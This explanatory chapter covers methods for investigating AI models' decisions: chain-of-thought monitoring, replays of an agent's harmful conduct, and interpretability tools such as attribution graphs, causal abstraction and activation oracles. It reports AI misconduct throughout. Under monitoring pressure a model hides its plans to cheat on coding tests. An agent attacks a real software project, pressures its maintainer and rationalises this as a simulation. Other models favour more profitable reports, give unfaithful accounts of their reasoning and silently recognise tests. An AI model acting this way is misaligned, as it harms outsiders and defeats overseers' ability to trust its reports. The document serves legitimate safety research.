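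Five commercial models, including Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, almost always picked the more profitable report when the prompt listed the expected reward for each option. They did so much less often when they had to work out the incentive from a description of the audit. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what repeated training might teach a model than of what current models do unprompted. But testing factors missing from a model's stated reasons takes little extra work, and a bank that didn't do it might never test the postcode.

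Penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought can make that reasoning less informative. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read the chain of thought and flagged plans to cheat. When the researchers lowered the reward for flagged plans, the model eventually learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure on chains of thought. An investigator who had only the chains of thought could not tell whether a model had stopped cheating or was hiding it.

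### Replaying an agent's harmful conduct

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise when AI agents began acting against people outside it. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer, but the attempt failed.

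One explanation was that the model thought everyone involved was part of the exercise. Its reasoning often said so. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers did not yet know in August how far the agent had believed this. If it had, the attack was a mistake about the facts. If it had not, the supposed simulation was a rationalisation for continuing with the task. The two explanations predict different results when investigators change the facts or question the model directly:

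| Check | If the belief caused the attack | If the belief was a rationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that the target is a real outsider | Attacks become rarer | Attacks continue |
| Ask whether attacking would harm real people | It says no | It may say yes |
| Examine its mistakes about what is real | They go in both directions | They favour continuing |

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran these checks for AISI in simulated copies of the exercise, where an attack could not reach anyone. They gave the model a summary of its work so far and either let it continue or asked whether an attack would do harm. In some runs they edited the summary to say the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

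The results suggested that the model was rationalising. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the edited summary did not lower the attack rate. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its mistakes were also one-sided, in that it wrongly concluded that targets were simulated but never gave a faulty argument that they were real. Models from other companies showed a similar but weaker pattern.

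The edited summary is not decisive on its own, because a model told that a person is real may not treat that as true. It might take the statement for part of the exercise. The direct questions partly address this problem, since they indicate that the model could recognise the harm. But a model may draw a different conclusion when asked about harm than when it is in the middle of a task.

Anthropic had found a similar contrast in an earlier assessment of separate incidents involving the same model. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the outputs the model had received during an incident, without the rest of the session. They judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had recognised real systems in only 1% of its actions. The outputs were the same, so something about the session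 must have changed how the model interpreted them.

Anthropic also replayed the July incident, and its results suggest that the timing of an edit matters. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the record, but in only 13% when its notes warned beforehand that real people could be hurt. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of runs, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. The 13% figure is uncertain because Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* gives 0–13% as the range for three other models in the same analysis. If Infobae's figure is right, the model did respond to a warning about harm given before the attack began. AISI's edits, which stated that the target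 was real, had no such effect, possibly because their wording or starting point was different.

Newer models attacked less often in these replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the decline. Either would lower the attack rate in a replay, but only better training should lower it when a model does not suspect a test.

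## Tracing and altering the computation inside a network

Editing a loan application can show that the postcode affects a model's decision, but different internal processes could produce the same decisions for every edit. A model might connect the postcode directly with rejection, or it might first classify the district as risky and reject the applicant because of that. Researchers with access to the network can look for an internal state that represents "risky district" and change it while keeping the application the same. If the model uses that classification to decide, its decision should change.

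A *circuit* is a part of a network, connecting some of its inputs to its outputs, that researchers propose as the source of a behaviour. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something people can recognise, such as a place name or a number ending in 9. A full explanation specifies both the steps of the computation and where in the network they happen.

### Attribution graphs

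*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. Its individual neurons were hard to interpret because each tended to have several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them.

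For each prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the active features and how strongly each one contributes to the others and to the next word. They removed the weakest contributions and manually grouped features with related meanings.

The substitute does not reproduce Claude exactly, so the graph includes its errors as extra nodes that nobody can interpret. The graph also uses Claude's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining how they were computed. A graph is therefore only a hypothesis about Claude, which the researchers tested by strengthening or suppressing features in Claude itself.

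The first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Claude could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it could have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin".

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but not the "say a capital" ones, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Claude complete the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most direct test, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento" although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

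If Claude had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this swap would not have changed its answer. The swap shows that the route through Texas was strong enough to determine the answer. The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Claude seems to have used both routes at once.

The method can also show which facts matter most in a judgment. In one prompt, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. In another case,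 a man had symptoms of heart failure and Claude suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it was comparing two diagnoses.

### Adding without carrying

When Claude added 36 and 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer without carrying.

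The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers made a graph for this conversation too and found the same features behind the answer. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. Claude's account doesn't reveal the mismatch, because the method it describes is valid and gives the same answer.

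An intervention on a different kind of text supports the last-digit path. Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and predicted the year 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active because 1995 is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The evidence that Claude does not carry digits is weaker, because it depends on finding no carrying step in an incomplete graph.

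### Calculation, invention and backward reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues also compared three cases in which Claude wrote out its reasoning:

| Problem | Written reasoning | Main path in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | Takes the square root of 64 | From 64 to 8 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | Claims to have used a calculator | No visible calculation |
| The same cosine, times 5, with a user's hint that the result is 4 | Presents 0.8 as the cosine | From the hinted 4, divided by 5, to 0.8 |

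Claude had no calculator, so the second explanation can be recognized as false without the graph. The third is harder to catch from the text alone, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755 and 0.8 looks like a rounded result. The graph shows that Claude instead got 0.8 from the hint, by working out which number would give 4 when multiplied by 5.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Claude's answer away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the hint, and each time Claude's reasoning arrived at the newly suggested answer. When they gave hints for the square root problem, Claude sometimes second-guessed itself but always ended with the correct result. That last test did not require a graph. The graph showed where the hint entered the reasoning and what Claude did with it.

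The label of invention is the least certain of the three, because Claude might have done some calculation that the graph missed, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines. The graphs don't show why Claude paid attention to the hint. The researchers also had a clear guess beforehand about what they would find in these prompts, which an auditor often would not have.

The researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their published examples come from these successes. The examples show that written reasoning can depart from the computation in these ways, but they don't measure how often it does.

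### Whether the account of addition generalises

Other researchers have found similar components in Llama 3.1 8B. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies single neurons that track the last digit and the tens digit of two-digit sums. *ADAG* (2026), which groups components automatically, found one group for sums near 42 and another for even sums. The first group was also active for sums near 140, so "sums near 42" describes it only roughly. Both results fit the idea that a model adds by combining several partial rules.

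Many models write a sum one digit at a time from left to right, so in longer sums they have to anticipate carries from columns they have not reached. *The Lookahead Limitation*, by Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, proposes that such models look only one column ahead. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so a carry into the hundreds is certain. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the last digits. Gemma-2 and Mistral, two families of open models, made most of their errors in cases like the second one. Baeumel and colleagues also found a circuit that supplies the carry from the next column and confirmed its role by intervening on it.

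Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model with this limit would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. They treat all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. If the digits are evenly distributed instead, a total of 9 comes up in 10% of sums, and a model that guesses in those cases would be right about 95% of the time. Gemma-2-2B scored 92.2% and Mistral-7B 94.0%, both consistent with this limit. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%, so it probably used some information from the last column too.

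Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found something between a rough estimate and a carry in Qwen3-4B, which they asked to add three ten-digit numbers. They define a *carry potential*, Φ, for each column:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the one after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The potential Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. The model's activations varied smoothly with Φ. They attribute its errors to a little noise, which can push Φ past a whole number. A model that stores a quantity like this is both estimating and carrying, so the contrast between the two may be too sharp.

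*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes another mechanism, in which transformers chain together steps for making and using carries. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a periodic mechanism in a model trained on modular (wrap-around) addition. At least one other model therefore uses mechanisms closely similar to Claude's combination of a rough estimate and a last digit, but this is not how language models add in general. An investigator still has to examine a particular model to learn how it handles a particular kind of sum.

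*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) had a language model group and name the features in graphs for about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 group names referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most named a piece of the input or a general tendency to output numbers. The groups scored well on the standard checks, so an automatically generated label can correctly describe when features are active without describing what they compute.

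### Swapping variables between inputs

*Causal abstraction* works in the opposite direction. Researchers start with a candidate algorithm and test whether a network carries it out. Suppose a bank's network seems to approve applicants only if they earn at least £22,000 and also live outside a suspect postcode. The candidate algorithm computes two yes-or-no variables, one for income and one for address, and approves the applicant if both are yes. A test of the income variable has four steps:

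1. Choose a mapping, which specifies the part of the network's activations that stands for the income variable.
2. Run the network on a *base* applicant with a low income and a good address, and on a *source* applicant with a high income and a suspect postcode. It rejects both.
3. Run the base applicant again, but copy in the part that stands for income from the source run. This is an *interchange intervention*.
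4. Compare the result with the algorithm's. With both variables now yes, the algorithm approves the applicant, so the network should too.

This pair is useful because the network rejected both applicants before the swap, so an approval after it cannot come from copying the source applicant's result.

Researchers repeat the test on many pairs and calculate the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

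accuracy = swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's ÷ all swaps tested

A score of 1 means every swap had the predicted effect. The score needs a baseline because the algorithm often predicts no change. If it predicts no change for 70% of the pairs, a swap that does nothing will score 0.7 on a network that gets the base cases right.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this idea to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. Roughly, the same "what if" statements must be true of both once the system's states are translated into the algorithm's variables. Whether a system meets the definition depends on which translations researchers allow. This choice mattered in an experiment where a network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched. Researchers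 could not find separate groups of neurons for the steps of the obvious algorithm, but they did find the steps after rotating the space of activations, which means describing each state by fixed mixtures of neurons. *Distributed alignment search* learns such a rotation by adjusting it until the swaps work.

### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute even this function. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, while another checks whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is.

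The network was small enough to examine exhaustively. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logical operations in about 536 ways on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 mappings with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

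The problem of multiple explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. More than one explanation remained even after selecting for simplicity.

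The count of 45,500 treats the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two explanations, so it overstates the number of different rules. A network may well contain redundant copies. But the two candidate algorithms have different intermediate steps, and the test gave no reason to prefer either. Anderson thought physiological data might settle disputes about mental images that behavioural data could not. Here the researchers could read and change every activation, but the usual criteria still did not determine which algorithm the network used.

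### Mappings that do the work themselves

A flexible enough mapping can make the test pass for almost any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for networks that solve the task, under fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always lead to different internal states and that each possible output can be produced by some internal state. An unrestricted mapping can then identify the input from the internal state, compute what the algorithm would do, and choose a new state that produces the right output. The network passes the test because the mapping itself carries out the algorithm.

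Their experiments showed that researchers can find such mappings in practice. The task was *indirect object identification*, in which the model reads that Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and has to supply "Juana". With a flexible mapping, language models from the open Pythia family reached an interchange accuracy of 100% while their weights were still random. The search also largely succeeded on two small trained models that cannot do the task. With linear mappings, which can only rotate the space of activations, a model scored nearly perfectly only once it was fully trained.

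A linear restriction therefore helps but does not solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no competent speaker of English follows, which is to use a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman". They found a feature in one Pythia model that appeared to implement it. One direction in the model's activations separates men from women, and another makes plural verbs more likely. The mapping joined these two directions, which the model does not ordinarily connect, so swapping in a woman pushed the model towards a plural verb.

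They found the same thing in a more believable case, two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Using a mapping slightly more flexible than a rotation, they located a variable for carrying the one. In the sum 27 + 64 = 91, swapping in "no carry" from another sum should give 81, and such swaps worked well. But when they removed the two dimensions that contained the variable, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Successful swaps alone are therefore poor evidence that this model carries, although the small drop does not prove that it ignores the variable, because networks can compensate for missing parts.

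The positions of ordinary inputs in activation space also helped distinguish genuine features from spurious ones. For a genuine feature, such as the subject's grammatical number, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the case of the spurious carry, sums with and without a carry lay together in a region where the variable had no effect on the output, and only the swap moved them out of it.

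### Different circuits and different conclusions

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about how much it matters that several circuits fit the same behavior. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to supply D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits had different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger, which might suggest that the models handle rare words differently.

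Further tests gave no sign of that. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most ranges alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare and common words also worked. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two separate rules, depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the six models where direct checks had confirmed that the rules used different components.

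Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, kept the task fixed and varied the analysis to study whether two competent auditors would give a regulator the same explanation of a system. The study covers 15,840 combinations of settings for finding circuits in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on the task with the two names. The settings, all taken from published implementations, include how to score a circuit and how to disable the connections outside it. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and which layers matter most.

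Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common (28%) attributed it to a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Using the same scoring method throughout reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Comparing only circuits of equal size, and leaving size out of the statement, reduced it to 27.1%.

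The disagreement matters more if these circuits perform different computations. Mahale argues that they do, because they succeed on different examples. Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means two circuits agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they agree perfectly.

That argument is weaker than it appears. A third of the statements came from circuits with only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of examples. If being right means preferring the correct name to the other one, guessing would score about as well. Circuits that cannot perform the task are poor evidence of how the model performs it. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method, and their circuits for the larger models kept most of the model's accuracy. Still, agreement beyond chance stayed low even among Mahale's most accurate circuits, so weak circuits do not fully explain the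 low agreement.

The two findings are compatible. Searches can select different connections for the same computation, so finding two different circuits is not good evidence of two rules. Different reasonable settings can also produce circuits that behave differently, so a circuit found with only one set of settings does not reliably show where a rule operates. Both studies are narrow. Mahale's covers one old model and one task, and Bayat Makou and colleagues ran only a smaller replication on a second task.

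### Restrictions that make a claim informative

Researchers can restrict the mapping before they begin the search, and they can run the same search on controls where it should fail. These controls can include an untrained copy of the network, a model that cannot do the task, and an algorithm that the model is unlikely to use, such as the rule linking gender to plural verbs. A high score on the trained network is weak evidence if the search scores equally well on the controls.

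The mapping should also work on inputs that were not used to find it. Sutter and colleagues proved only that a suitable mapping exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues also tie the question of which algorithm a system implements to generalisation and prediction. Testing on new inputs can reveal problems that the original inputs did not. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found features in GPT-2 small that responded strongly to particular names. When the wording of the prompts changed, the features could still respond to the names but have substantially less effect on the answer.

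Besides showing that a proposed feature *can* change the answer, researchers need to check whether the model normally depends on it. Munigety suppressed fifteen of the name features at once, and the model still gave the right name on 98% of prompts. Suppressing a feature weakened the model's preference for the right name, so the features contributed to the answer but weren't necessary for it. An explanation that named only those features would omit most of what produced the decision.

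A circuit should also work with only its listed connections. Some studies keep every outgoing connection from each selected component, even those outside the proposed circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Mahale recommends that anyone filing an explanation also publish the range of reasonable settings and the share of them that give the same result. With a tolerance of 20%, that share would have to be at least 80%, compared with 41% in the study.

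Showing that a decision depended on a particular internal representation takes less evidence than identifying the model's whole algorithm. The swap from Texas to California is good evidence that Claude's answer depended on an internal representation of the US state, even if many circuits could describe the rest of the computation. An investigator could make a similar claim about a bank's model. If copying a postcode-related representation from one applicant to another changes the decision, the model may be using the postcode, but the investigator's mapping between the postcode and that representation might have created the link. The evidence is much stronger if, once the representation is removed, changing the postcode no longer changes the decision but changing the income has the same effect as before.

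## Translating internal activations into written explanations

An investigator can test whether a bank's model uses the postcode by altering the internal state that represents it, but only after suspecting the postcode and finding that state. Two newer methods use a language model to put activations into words, so an investigator can start with a vague suspicion or none at all.

### Asking questions about an activation

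An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. They ran the model under study on some text and recorded its activations. They then gave the oracle a prompt with a question and a placeholder for each recorded activation. At each placeholder, they changed the oracle's own internal state:

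new state = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's state, v is the recorded activation, and the bars mean length. The oracle receives the direction of the recorded activation, rescaled to match the length of its own state.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. They were then tested on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the text, so an oracle could not find it by reconstructing what the model had read. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

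### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Researchers can train an oracle only on activations whose contents they already know something about. A *natural language autoencoder* does not have this limit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation, h, into a description of a few hundred words. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, giving ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

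loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / average of |h − h̄|²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 70% smaller than it would be if the reconstructor always returned the average, not that 70% of the description is true.

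The loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. This training brought the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4, and a penalty kept later descriptions close to the same style. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which is good evidence that the two copies had not developed a private code.

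### Suggested causes and independent checks

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the written descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian before the user had written anything that pointed to it. The user later mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations with five different languages, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the eventual reply and rarely named any other foreign language.

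The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. Finding an error this specific supports the descriptions, though retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were already active during the question and outweighed the feature for the tool's 92. The descriptions also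 referred to deception, but only when the model wrote its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive, but the graph doesn't test that interpretation.

The descriptions also contained signs that models recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of tests of whether a model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion. It also reports them in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

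Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Even if only 0.5% of descriptions wrongly referred to a test, independently of one another, this method would count about 22% of transcripts as showing awareness. The low figure for ordinary conversations makes an error rate that high unlikely, unless errors are more common on text that resembles a test. Sampling can also miss real awareness. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's own text showed awareness more often than the descriptions did, apparently because few of the sampled tokens fell in the relevant passage.

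Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should make suspicion more or less likely. Signs of awareness mostly became less common when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and rose or fell as expected when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing kinds of text, but they do not measure how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

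### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an accurate reconstruction does not show that a description is true. Their example describes a state as active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, replacing the second part, a claim about what the state does, with a false claim could leave the reconstruction score about the same.

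Suppose a description of a bank model's activation reads "applicant from a high-default district, so the application should fail". The reconstructor might rebuild the activation from the district alone. A high score would then be evidence that the model had represented the district, but not that the district was the reason for rejection.

Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about awareness of testing. The researchers' checks show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but it could represent either a belief about being tested or just the artificial style or formatting of the prompts.

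An editing experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tests whether a description can say something true about what an activation does. They asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line was about seeing a carrot and having to "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference, d, between the two results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

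new activation = h + α × |h| × d / |d|

The number α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other endings were muddled.

This is good evidence that the description contained information relevant to the rhyme. It does not answer the objection to the reconstruction score, because it comes from changing the activation and observing what the model wrote, and Šekrst and Geld accept that such interventions can test an explanation. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made that word more likely.

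A second intervention on the same couplet makes the original activation's role less certain. The researchers replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the "mouse" description, instead of adding the difference, and Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The plan may have been spread over several words or layers, or the reconstruction may have been too inaccurate. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers applied it at the layer where earlier work had located the plan. The description therefore seems to have identified a cause of the rhyme in Haiku, but in Opus the state it described may have been only one of several causes.

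In another experiment, the edited description did not contain the expected answer. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

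Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector may have worked like an added instruction that even numbers are penalised, so the result does not show that the model had a belief about its reward. They are right, but an investigator looking for the operative rule may not need to decide whether the state is a belief. It matters more whether the model's ordinary choice depended on the information about reward. Removing that information would provide stronger evidence of this than adding a new vector does.

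*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well a reconstructor distinguishes true descriptions of activations from false ones, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Each description was scored by how closely its reconstruction matched the original activation. The right description scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against versions with one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the right description scored higher only 60.2% of the time. The 95% interval (47% to 73%) includes 50%, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance on these.

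The score was more sensitive to wording than to truth. A false one-word change increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, but some of the changed claims may have been false to begin with, which would pull the result towards 50%. The experiment also tested only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, not claims about a model's plans or reasons.

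These results are compatible with the rhyme experiment. A small difference between two descriptions barely changes the reconstruction score, but steering rescales that difference to a chosen strength, so it can still have a large effect on the model's output.

Šekrst and Geld recommend that investigators report what a description identifies separately from any claim about what the internal state does, and label that claim a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use descriptions mainly as leads. Their autoencoders helped automated auditors uncover a hidden motive that researchers had planted in a model, though most audits without access to the training data still failed.

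### What the describing model contributes

Some claims in the descriptions are false. In the couplet experiment, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. In another case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a form of preference training to reduce such errors.

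Invented reasons are harder to check than invented quotations, which can be compared with the text. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can add a plausible inference that the activation does not contain. It also learned its style from Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking. If Claude assumed that models reject applicants because of low income, the verbalizer might learn to supply that reason. With oracles, the question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian may answer yes based on the question alone, whereas an autoencoder receives the same neutral prompt every time.

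One way to check whether the text follows the activation is to change the activation in a way that predicts a particular change in the text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with analogies such as

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Researchers combined the activations for the first three words of each analogy, subtracting one of them, and had the autoencoder describe the result. Across four open models, 80–87% of descriptions named the fourth word when the researchers took the activations at the words themselves. The subtracted word almost never appeared. The descriptions named the fourth word nearly as often (77–82%) in analogies where the third word's activation alone never led to a description naming it. The general knowledge of the autoencoder's verbalizer may have helped it complete some analogies,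 but its descriptions clearly depended on the activation.

A description can also omit something that the activation contains. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on those models' activations. They expected an oracle to become better at reading the word that its own training model was hiding. For models that gave hints and had trained only on the word game, the opposite happened:

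| Oracle's training activations came from | Named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| An ordinary model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

A simple classifier could still detect the word inside the oracle, so the information had reached it. Undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers made it more likely to give the word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on one of those words tended to miss that word. The effect was smaller for models that refused to give hints, and all the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model. Still, an oracle's failure to mention the postcode would be weak evidence that a bank's model ignored it, particularly if the oracle had learned from that model.

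Investigators also cannot rely on an oracle's stated confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

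| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Correct answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities of 20 listed words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

One oracle gave its confidence as "100" almost every time, and another reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up was much more informative than these reported scores.

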